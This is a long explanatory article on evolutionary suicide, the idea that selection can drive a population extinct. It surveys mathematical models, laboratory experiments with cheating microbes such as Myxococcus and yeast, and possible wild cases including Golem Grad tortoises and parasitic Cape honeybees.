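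These results assume that the predators hunt the two prey in separate places or at different times. If both prey live together and the predators take whichever they meet, the common species keeps the predators busy and so protects the rare one. The model then has no fold.

### Other ways for an equilibrium to disappear

In 2003, the ecologist Colleen Webb catalogued the abrupt changes through which evolving populations could go extinct. In Vitale and Kisdi's summary of the catalogue, a fold is one possibility. An equilibrium can also lose its stability in a way that lets a small disturbance set off ever-wider swings. A population that already cycles can lose its stable cycle, or its swings can grow until they reach a critical density, as happened to the overexploited prey in the previous section.

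Growing population swings explain how evolutionary suicide can occur in models like those of Parvinen and Dieckmann, where selection is optimising, meaning it steadily increases some quantity whichever type is common. A type that cannot persist can invade a steady population only if the residents' trait affects its growth. It can sometimes invade a fluctuating population without this effect, because its success there depends on its average growth over good and bad years.

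In an invented example, each individual leaves bNe^(−N) offspring, where N is the population's density and b is an inherited fecundity. Individuals leave few offspring in dense populations because food runs short, and few in sparse ones because mates are hard to find, so the population dies out if it falls below a critical density. A mutant with fecundity b′ multiplies by b′/b per generation on average, so selection always raises b. The population can persist once b exceeds about 2.7 and can hold a steady density until b reaches about 6.7, after which it fluctuates. At b = 19, the densest possible generation is about 10.3, and the next has a density of 0.069, just above the critical density of 0.056. Once selection raises b to 20, a peak of 10.8 is followed by a density of 0.047, below the critical density of 0.053, and the population dies out.

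Parvinen and Brännström (2016), in *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, found this kind of collapse among animals that search for breeding sites. In one version of their model, a site produces young only if exactly two animals occupy it. Selection favours animals that avoid joining a pair, since a third arrival prevents all three from breeding there. This avoidance usually stabilizes the population. But if the animals are fecund enough for their numbers to fluctuate chaotically, it can widen the fluctuations until the population falls below its critical density.

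They also found a route closer to the tragedy of the commons. Suppose two animals at a site leave 9 offspring each and three leave 5 each, so the third arrival lowers the site's total from 18 to 15. An animal that finds a pair may still do better by joining it, because it could run out of time before finding another site. As more animals join pairs, the population produces fewer offspring, and in some cases its equilibrium disappears at a fold.

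### A gradual route to zero

Boldin and Kisdi found an exception to the rule that evolutionary suicide needs an abrupt transition. In their models of a pathogen, each host meets the same number of other hosts no matter how few remain. Modelers often assume this for sexually transmitted infections, because animals seek out mates even when mates are scarce, and for infections in herds, because herds stay close together as they shrink.

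The pathogen's growth then depends on the *fraction* of hosts that are uninfected. The earlier proof fails because it requires calculating a mutant's invasion fitness when the population is extinct, and this fraction is undefined when there are no hosts. The reasoning about an almost empty habitat also fails, because a host population of ten with four uninfected animals is as good for the pathogen as one of 10,000 with 4,000. Selection can therefore continue to favour strains that are destroying their hosts even near extinction, and both populations can decline smoothly to zero.

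A pathogen can drive its hosts extinct by evolving to be less deadly. In one example, infected hosts breed at half the normal rate, and strains that kill their hosts more slowly are also somewhat less infectious. When the pathogen starts out highly virulent, selection favours milder strains because their hosts live longer and have more time to pass on the infection. More hosts become infected, births fall, and the hosts die out when the death rate from infection has dropped to about 6.25. If the pathogen starts out mild, the death rate from infection settles at about 0.84 and the hosts survive.

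Contact between hosts must eventually fall as the population shrinks, if only because the last few cannot find one another. Boldin and Kisdi show that once their models include this, evolutionary suicide is strictly impossible unless the hosts have an Allee effect. The pathogen may still reduce its hosts to so few that they die out by chance.

### Losing cooperation, mates or migrants

A population can also go extinct when selection reduces what its members contribute to one another. In *Adaptive dynamics of cooperation may prevent the coexistence of defectors and cooperators*, Parvinen (2010) modelled groups whose members contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied and shared equally. If the multiplier is low, selection favours ever-smaller contributions until the population falls below a critical density and dies out, whereas if it is high, contributions settle at an intermediate level.

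The multiplier can determine whether the population keeps declining. In an invented example with a multiplier of 3 and groups of five, each unit contributed returns 0.6 to the giver, so individuals do better by giving less. If falling cooperation thins out the population and groups shrink to two, each unit returns 1.5 and individuals do better by giving more, which can halt the decline. With a multiplier of 1.5, a unit returns only 0.75 even in a group of two, so the decline continues.

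Altruism can disappear in a similar way in highly mobile populations. In a model by Jean-François Le Galliard and colleagues, which Dieckmann and Ferrière describe, such a population can sustain itself only if its members help one another. Individuals that help slightly less still receive full help from their neighbours, so they spread until too little help remains to sustain the population.

A population can go extinct by evolving to move too little. In the model of linked local populations, leaving home is dangerous, so selection favours individuals that stay. Some local populations cannot sustain themselves when small and depend on immigrants, so the whole network collapses when too few animals travel. Conflict between the sexes can also drive a population extinct, as Rankin, Dieckmann and Kokko found when they modelled males that harm the females they compete for.

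### How other species change the outcome

Competitors can turn a modest evolutionary change into an extinction. Hin and de Roos (2019), in *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, studied predators that change their diet as they grow, as many fish do. The juveniles compete with another species for the same small food, and the adults eat that species. They assume that a body better suited to hunting as an adult is worse at feeding as a juvenile.

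Suppose first that the adults eat only the species that competes with their young for food, not the young themselves. They keep the competing species rare, so the juveniles have plenty of food and grow quickly. Competition is strongest among the adults, and selection favours better hunters even though their young feed less efficiently. Eventually the predators can no longer persist. The competing species then multiplies and eats so much of the food that juvenile predators cannot grow, so the predators cannot return.

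Cannibalism reverses the direction of selection. Adults that also eat juveniles control the competing species less effectively, so food for juveniles becomes scarce and selection favours bodies suited to juvenile feeding. The trait settles at a value where the predators persist. Cannibalism therefore protects the population, even though individuals do it for food.

This result depends on the food levels and trade-offs in the model. With other values, non-cannibalistic predators that switch diet in this way stop evolving just short of the extinction threshold, though a large mutation or a disturbance could still push them past it. In versions where the adults also eat the small food, evolutionary suicide disappears if they eat it efficiently enough, because the predators evolve into superior competitors for that food and give up hunting.

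Evolution in one species can also drive another extinct. *Coevolution of the reckless prey and the patient predator* (2021) describes how prey evolution can drive predators extinct, which it calls evolutionary murder. This is more likely when the prey evolve faster. Dieckmann and Ferrière note that as a predator population gradually shrinks in this way, it also produces fewer mutants, which makes it less able to respond.

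### What the models assume, and how often suicide occurs in them

Most of these models assume that offspring inherit their parent's trait exactly, apart from rare, small mutations, and that population size settles before the next mutant appears. Sexual populations, however, contain many types at once. Dieckmann and Ferrière simulated one with ten genes affecting a competitive trait, and selection pushed the trait past the best value for the population until the population was close to extinction. Variation can delay extinction because when the most extreme individuals die without reproducing, the others face less competition. The population may then remain close to extinction for a while. A shortage of genetic variation also slows the approach to extinction, but it does not prevent evolutionary suicide if new mutations keep arising.

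The standard equations also leave out chance, which matters in small populations. *Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games* compared the equations' predictions with simulations of finite populations. Some populations below a threshold size went extinct in ways the equations did not predict, mainly because of random changes in how common each type was.

Other biological details can remove the danger. *A Stochastic Adaptive Dynamics Model for Bacterial Populations* (2021) includes dormancy, in which cells become inactive and can revive later. The simulated bacteria sometimes became extremely scarce for short periods but never committed evolutionary suicide. The paper conjectures that dormancy makes evolutionary suicide impossible, but does not prove it.

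Evolutionary suicide is much more common in some models than in others. *ESS for life-history traits of cooperating consumers facing cheating mutants* (2010) models consumers that feed and breed in seasons, and reports that the strategy no mutant can invade always leads to suicide, while a cooperative strategy can let consumers and their food coexist. Parvinen and Brännström, by contrast, found that selection usually stabilised their model populations and only occasionally caused extinction. Dieckmann and Ferrière conclude that suicide occurs in a wide variety of ecological settings, not just in specially contrived models.

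That variety shows that suicide does not depend on one unusual mechanism, but it is little evidence of how common suicide is in nature. Theorists often choose a model because it might produce suicide. Vitale and Kisdi even give a method for constructing birth functions that cause it at a chosen level of foraging, and they describe the birth function as the least justified part of their model. Estimating how common suicide is would require knowing how often real populations have both an abrupt edge and selection towards it. This means measuring what happens at traits and densities that a surviving population may never reach, which is easier with microbes in a laboratory than with animals in the wild.

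## Do cheating microbes destroy their own populations?

Cheating microbes have destroyed whole laboratory populations, though in other cultures they coexist with cooperators or die out while the cooperators survive. The clearest collapses occurred in a soil bacterium whose cheaters undermine its defence against starvation. In yeast, cheaters can make up more than 90% of a population and barely reduce its size, but they leave it much more vulnerable to a sudden loss of cells. In all these experiments, researchers chose the strains, mixed them and decided how often to starve or dilute them. The results therefore show that cheating can destroy a population, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens in the wild.

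### Spores and cheaters in a soil bacterium

*Myxococcus xanthus* preys on fungi and other bacteria. When food runs out, its cells exchange chemical signals and gather in groups of tens of thousands to build a fruiting body. As Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024) describe in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, only a small minority then become spores, which can survive until food returns. The rest die or remain ordinary rod-shaped cells.

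Some mutants make too little of a signal that this process requires. On their own, they form few or no spores. Among normal cells, they respond to the others' signals, and a larger share of the mutants than of the normal cells become spores. The signals are a public good, and these mutants are cheaters.

Cheaters can have a large advantage. In one round of starvation reported in *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development*, a cheater that started as 1% of the cells produced about 25% of the spores. With the same advantage in a second round, it would produce about 92% of them, leaving few cells to make the signal.

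Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer tested such mixtures in an experiment published in 2003. According to *MyxoEE-2*, a web page about the experiment, they mixed three genetically distinct cheaters with cooperators at a ratio of 1 to 99. In each of five cycles, the mixtures grew in nutrient-rich broth and then starved for five days on agar plates.

In some mixtures, cheaters coexisted with the cooperators for extended periods. In others, cheating made the population crash, and the cheaters died out while cooperators survived. Cheaters of this species have also driven entire laboratory populations extinct, as Schaal and colleagues note in reviewing this and related experiments.

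Cheaters can eliminate themselves because they depend on the cells they are replacing. Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*, studied a mutant that lacks a short-range signal. It could cheat only if the starting mixture contained enough normal cells. A cheater that becomes too common therefore loses its advantage, but by then the population may have too few signalling cells to make many spores.

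The extinctions come close to evolutionary suicide. Normal cells make plenty of spores when they starve without cheaters, but the population loses this ability as cheaters spread through the mixture. However, the researchers introduced the cheaters instead of waiting for them to arise. At least one cheater came from a line that had evolved in nutrient-rich liquid, where forming spores brought no benefit. Selection had favoured or tolerated the loss of spore formation there, and later spread the cheater during the starvation cycles.

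One population recovered from a crash after a cheater mutated into a new cooperator, which the researchers called Phoenix. *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* (Chen, Velicer and Yu, 2017) traces the change to a single mutation that disabled a small RNA molecule. That molecule had prevented the cheater from forming spores even when it was starving. Phoenix displaced the original cooperator, and its cheating parent could not exploit it. A crash can thus give a rare mutation a chance to spread, but the mutation may not arise in time.

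### A model in which cheaters always cause collapse

Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017) proved in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* that cheaters always destroy the population in a simple mixed culture. In a chemostat, fresh medium flows into a vessel and culture flows out at the same rate. Cells persist only if they multiply fast enough to replace those that flow out.

In the model, cells cannot use the incoming nutrient until an enzyme digests it. Cooperators put a fraction q of their food into growth and the rest into making the enzyme. Cheaters put all of it into growth. If X₁ is the density of cooperators and X₂ the density of cheaters, they change as follows:

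dX₁/dt = X₁(qF − D)

dX₂/dt = X₂(F − D)

Here F is the growth rate of a cell that puts all its food into growth, and D is the rate at which the outflow removes cells. F depends on how much digested food is available. Cheaters outgrow cooperators by (1 − q)F, so the ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls whenever there is digested food. If growth continues, the cooperators disappear, followed by the enzyme, the digested food and finally the cheaters. If growth stops before then, the outflow still removes all the cells.

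In the paper's numerical example, q is 0.8 and D is 1. Cooperators at a steady density have F = 1.25, so a rare cheater has an invasion fitness of 0.25. Cheaters that started as one cell in a million would be as numerous as the cooperators after the inflow had replaced the vessel's volume about 55 times.

The population does not shrink smoothly to nothing as they spread. One can see this by fixing the cooperators' share at successive values and solving the example's equations for the density of cells that the culture can sustain:

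| Cooperators' share of cells | Sustainable density of cells (incoming nutrient = 1) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.31 |
| about 32% | 0.10 |
| below 32% | none |

At about 32%, the stable density meets the critical density in a fold, the same kind of abrupt threshold that makes evolutionary suicide possible in the model of cautious prey. Cheaters still outgrow cooperators there, so selection pushes the culture past the threshold. The calculation assumes that cell numbers settle faster than cheaters spread, but the proof does not require this.

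Without cheaters, cooperators can persist indefinitely if they start with enough enzyme or digested food. With too little, they cannot feed themselves and the outflow removes them (an Allee effect).

The result depends on strict assumptions: the culture is perfectly mixed, both types use food equally well, cells that make the enzyme have no better access to the digested food than cells that don't, and losing the enzyme has no harmful side effects. Schuster and colleagues offer the model as a baseline. They acknowledge that microbiologists have reported surprisingly few such collapses, and they knew of none in a chemostat.

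### Yeast that share their sugar

Yeast cells that feed on sucrose violate one of these assumptions. They digest the sucrose just outside the cell membrane with an enzyme called invertase. About 99% of the resulting glucose and fructose diffuses away to other cells, leaving about 1% for the cell that made the enzyme.

This small private share matters when cells are sparse. Little sugar then accumulates in the medium, so cooperators grow slowly on what they keep, and cheaters grow even more slowly. In a dense culture, all the cells have plenty of sugar, and cheaters grow faster because they do not use resources to make the enzyme. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (Allen and Nowak, 2013) explains that theory predicts the two types can coexist when cooperators receive some of the benefit they create. If all of it goes to others, cooperation should disappear unless something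 else supports it.

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, followed this competition as the number of cells changed. They mixed normal yeast with a strain that lacked the invertase gene and labelled the two with different fluorescent proteins to count them separately. Each day, they let the cultures grow for 23.5 hours and then diluted them 667-fold into fresh medium. Earlier experiments had restarted every round at the same density, which hid the effect of cheating on population size.

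Cheaters spread until cooperators made up only 8.6% of the cells. Yet the mixture settled at about 57,800 cells per microlitre, only about 3% below the 59,600 for cooperators alone, because a small minority of cooperators could digest enough sucrose for nearly the whole population. In the chemostat example, the population collapses before cooperators become this rare.

The cultures usually overshot this balance at first. When cheaters became too common, sugar ran short and the population shrank. Cooperators then had the advantage and became more common. Sugar accumulated and the population grew, which favoured cheaters again. The swings became smaller until the mixture reached a steady state.

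### The boundary between survival and extinction

Sanchez and Gore started 60 cultures with different densities and different shares of cooperators and followed them for five days, or about 50 generations. They plotted each culture as a moving point, with density on one axis and the cooperators' share on the other. A line called a separatrix divided the cultures that spiralled towards coexistence from those that went extinct.

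The line slopes because survival depends largely on the density of cooperators. Suppose, as a simplification, that a culture needs 1,000 cooperators per microlitre at the end of the day to survive the next dilution. It then needs a total of 1,000 cells per microlitre if every cell cooperates, but 10,000 if only one in ten does.

In cultures on the extinction side of the line, cooperators became more common even as the population died out. Selection was favouring the type that could sustain the population, but too late to save it. A strain must multiply 667-fold between dilutions to keep its numbers steady, so if cooperators multiply 300-fold and cheaters 100-fold, the cooperators' share rises while both types disappear.

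The plot also shows how cheaters can do great damage without changing the number of cells much. In the simplified example, a pure culture with 60,000 cooperators per microlitre has 60 times as many as it needs, while a mixture with 5,000 has only five times as many as it needs. The mixture has almost as many cells in total but is much closer to the boundary.

Sanchez and Gore tested this by diluting cultures 32,000-fold for one day and then returning to the usual 667-fold. All six pure cultures recovered, and all six mixed cultures went extinct. In trials with ten strengths of shock, mixed populations could withstand only about a fifth of the dilution that pure ones could. This gap is smaller than the twelvefold one in the simplified example, perhaps because cooperators outgrow cheaters when cells are sparse.

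A lasting change in conditions could also be fatal if it came quickly. When the daily dilution jumped from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, only one of six mixed populations survived, compared with all six pure ones. When the dilution instead rose to 1,333-fold for ten days before rising to 1,739-fold, all six mixed populations survived. In those ten days they had reached a new balance, which was on the safe side of the boundary for the harsher conditions.

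The mixed populations persisted until the researchers changed the conditions, so these extinctions are not evolutionary suicide. They resemble what Dieckmann and Ferrière call evolutionary deterioration, except that the populations became fragile without becoming noticeably smaller, so cell counts alone would not have revealed the danger.

Schuster and colleagues describe a separate model, by Rauch, Kondev and Sanchez, in which low population density favours cooperators over cheaters but high density better protects the population against accidents. Staying sparse would therefore not be a simple remedy for cheating.

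### When collapse rescues cooperation

A population that divides into groups can recover from a collapse caused by cheaters, and the collapse itself can help it recover. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2017) models cells that repeatedly form random groups, share a public good within them and then merge into one pool.

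Suppose that 20% of the cells are cooperators. If each group starts with 10,000 cells, every group contains close to 20% cooperators, and all the groups do about equally well. If a collapse leaves so few cells that each group starts with one, a fifth of the groups consist entirely of cooperators. If only those groups survive, the merged population will have no cheaters, at least until new ones arise by mutation. In the simulations, cheaters repeatedly invaded, the population crashed, and cooperators rebuilt it.

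Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues tested the main steps with engineered *Escherichia coli*. Their cooperators released a signalling molecule that switched on a gene for tolerating the antibiotic gentamicin. Cheaters could respond to the molecule but did not make it. The researchers distributed the bacteria among small wells, let the molecule accumulate for 15.5 hours and then added the antibiotic.

When the wells began with many cells, populations with 20% cooperators declined sharply, and a higher dose caused a deeper collapse. The researchers then spread bacteria at these lower densities across new wells. After the deeper collapse, the new wells received so few cells that some contained only cooperators, and those wells survived more often than the others. When the researchers pooled the survivors, cooperators had typically become more common and the population had recovered.

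This supports the mechanism but does not show a population repeatedly going through the cycle. For much of the second round, the researchers measured groups of only cooperators or only cheaters and calculated the whole population's fate from those measurements. They also did the dividing and pooling themselves. Some cheaters survived without the public good because they had mutated to resist the antibiotic, though this was less common when the collapse was severe.

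Rescue also requires that some cooperators survive the collapse and start new groups away from cheaters. Groups founded by very few cells have high relatedness, which favours cooperation in other settings too. A chemostat has no separate groups in which cooperators could escape cheaters, so the population does not recover from the same collapse.

### Bacteria that poison themselves

The *Paenibacillus* cultures that acidified their medium and died within a day destroyed themselves in a different way. Ratzke and colleagues describe the change in pH as a "public bad" that all the cells produce and suffer from. The danger comes from having too many cells, rather than too few cooperators as in *Myxococcus* and yeast.

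Dilution therefore affects the two problems differently. When Ratzke and colleagues diluted *Paenibacillus* 100-fold every day in moderately buffered medium, the population swung between high and low densities, because each crash left a sparse culture that grew well the next day. But a strong dilution wiped out yeast populations with many cheaters.

Bacteria can also kill themselves by making their medium too alkaline. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* reports this in *Pseudomonas veronii*, which raises the pH although it prefers a lower one. Adding a buffer often made little difference to the final pH but saved the cells by delaying the change.

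Two other experiments bear on whether selection can spread a trait that causes ecological suicide. In a yeast study that Schuster and colleagues describe, cells that used glucose quickly and wastefully completely displaced cells that used it slowly and efficiently. But the wasteful yeast could live without the efficient kind, so the population survived. Mutants of several *Burkholderia* species poison themselves because they cannot sense crowding, whereas normal cells sense it and change their metabolism in time. This would count as evolutionary suicide only if the mutants also outcompeted normal cells before the culture died.

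Ratzke and colleagues give some reasons to think that self-poisoning could occur in soil. Their bacteria reached densities found in soil, their medium resisted changes in pH slightly better than soil does, and the cultures also died when fed starch. About 0.2% glucose was enough to cause a collapse. But the cultures were liquid and well mixed, so acid spread away from the cells that made it, and there was nowhere less acidic for cells to survive.

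### How well these cultures represent nature

Yeast that cannot make invertase also occur outside the laboratory. According to MIT News' *cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*, about 12% of the yeast sequenced in one study lacked a gene for the enzyme. This shows that potential cheaters exist, but not that they live among cooperators or have harmed them. Strains without the gene may live mostly on other sugars.

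The dilutions are harder to match to nature. A 667-fold dilution discards about 99.85% of the cells every day, and the 32,000-fold shock discards 99.997%. Rain, drying or predators may sometimes kill as large a share, but the exact position of the boundary in the yeast experiment depends on its dilution schedule. The more general result, that a population can lose its capacity to recover before it loses many cells, does not depend on those numbers.

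Laboratory food may also make cheating look more common than it is. In a 2024 study, Schaal and colleagues grew two kinds of *Myxococcus* cheater separately from cooperators, in rich or poor medium, then mixed one cheater with every nine cooperators and starved them. Both kinds of cheater had a strong advantage when cheaters and cooperators had all grown in rich medium. One kind lost it whenever the cooperators had grown in poor medium, and the other lost it only when the cheaters had too. The poor medium didn't reduce the number of spores that cheaters or cooperators made on their own, so it must have changed how they interacted. Wild *Myxococcus* that has just run out of prey may often be more like the cells grown in poor medium.

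A cheater may also be able to exploit only a few strains. Schaal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*, mixed a cheater with its close laboratory relative and with 23 wild strains from around the world. The cheater outcompeted its relative but made almost no spores when mixed with any of the wild strains. A cooperative laboratory strain also failed against them, so their resistance was not specific to cheaters. *Myxococcus* strains often attack unfamiliar members of their own species.

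Attacks between strains can keep a foreign cheater from spreading, but they can also destroy a population that contains no cheaters. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, paired nine strains from distant places, all of which formed spores well on their own. In most pairings both strains suffered, and some mixed populations died out.

Resistance to cheating can also appear without fighting or a history of exploitation. Schaal and colleagues tested the same cheater against nine descendants of a related laboratory strain that it could exploit, each with at most 20 new mutations. The descendants had evolved in rich medium, where they neither formed spores nor met cheaters. The cheater still had no advantage over two of them, each of which differed from the ancestral strain by only ten mutations.

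These limits on cheating are weakest where a new cheater first appears. A mutant starts out among cells nearly identical to its parent, the cells it can most likely exploit. In a patch of soil occupied by one clone, it could spread and leave too few spores to survive the next famine. It would have much more difficulty invading neighbouring patches that hold other strains, so the damage could remain local even if the cheater destroyed the whole group it arose in.

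## Has evolutionary suicide happened outside the laboratory?

None of the best-known candidates shows both selection spreading a trait through a viable population and that trait then driving the population extinct. The closest examples are on a smaller scale. Selfish workers have destroyed thousands of honeybee colonies, and cancers kill the bodies in which they evolve, but the bee and animal populations persist. Male behaviour may be driving a tortoise population on a lake island extinct, but nobody has shown that selection made the males more aggressive.

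### What would count as evidence

Biologists can't study a population directly after it has destroyed itself, so they have to rely on evidence such as old counts and museum specimens. These may show that the population shrank and that its members changed, but they rarely show which individuals left the most offspring.

To make a convincing case, researchers would have to show that a trait was heritable, that its carriers were leaving more offspring than their neighbours while the population declined, and that the spread of the trait caused the decline. To establish the cause, they would need to rule out hunting, disease and changes in the weather, ideally by finding a similar population that kept the earlier trait and survived.

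Even when selection drives a population towards extinction, the last individuals often die of something else. Suppose selection reduces a population from 5,000 to 50, and a cold winter kills those 50. The winter would look like the cause, although a population of 5,000 would have survived it. The opposite mistake is to blame selection for an extinction that an outside change caused. This can happen with an evolutionary trap, in which past selection produced a behaviour that was harmless to the population until a sudden change in surroundings made it fatal.

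The soybean experiment by Gersani and colleagues meets few of these requirements. The loss of seed in shared pots is a component tragedy, but no population evolved or collapsed. Some of the extra root growth may have been unrelated to competition, because a plant in a shared pot can reach more soil. To test for evolution, researchers would have to grow plants in shared soil for many generations and measure whether heavy rooting spread and how much the population's seed production fell.

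### Male aggression in lizards and mites

Male common lizards bite females when they mate. In *Sex ratio bias, male aggression, and population collapse in lizards*, Le Galliard, Fitze and colleagues (2005) tested how an excess of males affects a population. They stocked each of 12 netted enclosures, 10 metres square, with about 73 lizards, including 18 adults. Six enclosures had 14 adult males and four adult females, and the other six had the reverse.

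After a year, the populations with extra males had fallen to about 35 lizards, while the others had grown to about 118. Some of this gap was inevitable, because the populations with extra males began with ten fewer adult females. But the females in these populations also produced about two fewer hatchlings each, had more than twice as many mating scars and were more likely to die.

The extra deaths came after winter, in the mating season, and the females had grown as much as those in the other enclosures. Both facts point to injury by males more than to competition for food. Males survived about equally well in both treatments, so as females died, the proportion of males rose from 56.5% to 81%, which exposed the remaining females to even more attacks.

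In Le Galliard and colleagues' simulations, this feedback made the risk of extinction rise about ten times as fast as in a model that ignored the sexes. Including two sexes without aggression only doubled that rate. Le Galliard and colleagues also report that in 16 other experimental populations, the share of males rose from 40% to 61% over four years while numbers fell and many populations died out. Those records fit the explanation but do not isolate aggression as the cause.

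The enclosure experiment shows a component tragedy, but the collapse from aggression appears only in the simulations. The experiment does not show evolution causing a collapse, because the researchers set the sex ratio themselves and did not test whether more aggressive males left more offspring. They suggest that the lizards face an evolutionary trap, in which the males' existing behaviour could start to destroy populations if warmer springs allowed more males to survive.

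Pandey, Porwal and colleagues found similar harm in soil mites in *Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size* (2026). Some males of *Sancassania berlesei* are "fighters" that kill rivals with thickened legs, while others are unarmed "scramblers". The researchers replaced the males in 16 laboratory populations so that each contained only one kind of male. Populations with fighters were smaller, and they recovered only partly after 90 hours at 40°C.

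This is another component tragedy that the researchers set up. They had to bring in fighters from a better-fed stock, because juveniles short of food rarely become fighters. In a population left to itself, hunger might therefore limit the number of fighters.

### Tortoises on an island

A current case in the wild is on Golem Grad, an island in Lake Prespa in North Macedonia. *From Prespa to the New York Times* (Ефтимовски, 2026) reports that about 1,000 Hermann's tortoises live there, with as many as 19 adult males for every adult female. Males ram and bite females until they can mate, and some females fall to their deaths from the cliffs while trying to escape. According to models, the last female could be gone by 2083 if the trend continues.

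*Self‑destructive behaviour among Hermann's tortoises on a Macedonian island*, an essay from The Conversation reposted on QOSHE, describes the island as the only known case of "demographic suicide" in the wild. The adults have no predators there, and the population is extremely dense, at about 50 tortoises per hectare. PETBOOK's *Unbelievable male turtles push females off the cliff* gives counts of 45 adult females in 2009, 20 in 2024 and 15 in 2025.

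Demographic suicide is a broader idea than evolutionary suicide because a population can destroy itself without any recent change in its inherited traits. People may have started the shortage of females among Golem Grad's tortoises by bringing too few to the island. The tortoises cannot swim across the lake, and the oldest males have numbers engraved on their shells. But PETBOOK reports that the sex ratio among young tortoises is still fairly balanced. An uneven founding group therefore cannot fully explain the shortage, and females must also be disappearing as they mature.

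*Is sexual brutality maladaptive under high population density?* suggests that the males' forced mating evolved elsewhere, at lower densities, where it did less harm. The study compared Golem Grad with Konjsko, a mainland site where tortoises also live at high density but the sex ratio is balanced. Mating had injured 25% of females at Konjsko and 75% on the island, where males also pursued females too young to breed.

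The evidence therefore fits an evolutionary trap better than evolutionary suicide. The case for evolutionary suicide would be stronger if island males were more aggressive than mainland males under the same conditions, if their sons inherited the difference, and if the most aggressive males fathered the most young.

A shortage of females can also arise without aggression. *Sex Ratio Bias and Extinction Risk in an Isolated Population of Tuatara* (Grayson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2014) describes a falling share of females among tuatara, which are lizard-like reptiles, on a small New Zealand island. A tuatara's sex depends on the temperature of its nest, so warm nests can produce too many males whatever the adults do.

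### Honeybee workers that lay eggs

In most honeybees, workers cannot mate, and their unfertilised eggs can develop only into males. If the colony has a queen, other workers usually destroy these eggs. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a subspecies from the south of South Africa, can produce daughters without mating. These daughters are almost genetically identical to their mother.

In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape bees north into the range of another subspecies, whose colonies then began to die. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, found that Cape workers could take over because their ovaries become active even when the host colony has a queen, and because the host's workers don't destroy their eggs. All the parasites in the north descend from one worker.

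*Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that the parasites do not forage and that the host colony eventually loses its queen. As parasites replace its workers, the colony dwindles and dies, but some parasites move on to other nests. When Lubbe (2005) exposed healthy colonies to heavily infested hives, 95% died or abandoned their hives within 12 months. In *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, Neumann and Pirk (2019) put the losses at thousands of colonies a year and the clone's range at about 275,000 square kilometres.

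Among whole animals, this case comes closest to a collapse caused by evolution. Workers differ genetically in how readily they become the dominant egg-layers, and Neumann and Pirk argue that selection among the parasites has favoured the most dominant type. A thesis, *Reproductive conflicts in honeybee colonies*, reports evidence that selection in the clone is short-sighted, favouring workers that outcompete others in their present colony even if that makes it harder for their descendants to reach the next one.

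However, the colony collapses rather than the population. Like any deadly parasite, the Cape clone survives as long as it can reach new hosts. It also arrived through an outside change, and Lubbe attributes the whole problem to beekeeping practices. In the Cape bees' own range, workers rarely reproduce in colonies that have a queen.

Hosts also have some defence. Neumann and Pirk put 50 young parasitic workers into each of four colonies and later repeated the test with new parasites. On average, 19.7% of the parasites disappeared each day in the first test and 39.4% in the second. Cape workers need about 6.5 days to start reproducing, and most disappeared before then. The host bees also removed some unrelated workers of their own subspecies, but more slowly.

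### Traits that endanger whole lineages

Over millions of years, selection might favour traits that help individuals but make their species more likely to die out. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, lists large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as proposed examples, and treats evolutionary suicide as the extreme case.

Blaire Van Valkenburgh and colleagues based the argument about body size on fossils of extinct North American dogs. A larger dog can win more fights and kill larger prey. But a large predator cannot get enough energy from mice and insects, so as the dogs evolved to be larger, they came to depend almost entirely on meat from large animals. An area can feed only a few such predators, and they have little else to eat when their prey become scarce. In two major groups of dogs, species survived for less time as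 they became larger and more specialised.

Size can also increase over time without selection for large individuals. The earliest mammals were small and could not become much smaller, so even random changes would have produced more large species than tiny ones. Jablonski considers this the best explanation for the rise in average size across all mammals, whose most common size is still about 100 grams. The average size in a group can also rise because its small species die out more often or produce fewer new ones. Jablonski describes a study of hoofed mammals in which maximum size rose even though lineages generally did not become larger.

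These alternatives weaken the general argument from body size more than the specific one about dogs. But even if selection did make the dogs larger, their shorter survival does not show that they would have died out in a constant environment. Their extinction may also have required a change in prey or the arrival of competitors.

The individual advantage is easier to calculate for self-fertilisation. An average outcrossing plant passes on one copy of a gene by pollinating other plants for every copy it passes on through its own seeds. A mutant that fertilises its own seeds and still sends out pollen passes on two copies through its seeds and one through pollen, for a total of three instead of two. If inbred seedlings survive only a fraction w as well as others, the total is 2w + 1, so the mutant spreads if w is greater than one half.

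Emma Goldberg and colleagues compared plants that can fertilise themselves with plants that reject their own pollen in the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and potatoes. Lineages that reject their own pollen gained species faster, after accounting for extinctions. The ability to self-fertilise keeps evolving, but lineages that acquire it tend to leave fewer descendant species. A likely reason is that self-fertilising plants have less genetic variation and so adapt less well when conditions change.

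This evidence is indirect, because the method infers past extinctions from a family tree of living species. Self-fertilising plants may also be more common in places where populations are short-lived anyway, because a single seed can found a new population. The habitat, rather than self-fertilisation, could then cause many of the extra extinctions. Self-fertilisation can even save a population whose plants are too far apart to exchange pollen.

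### Cancer and genes that distort the sex ratio

Selection among cells can also destroy the body they belong to. In a healthy body, most cells divide only when new cells are needed. A mutant cell that divides when it isn't needed leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and further mutations can make the resulting tumour grow until it kills the body. The competition among cells is then a collapsing tragedy, because the tumour dies with the body it depends on.

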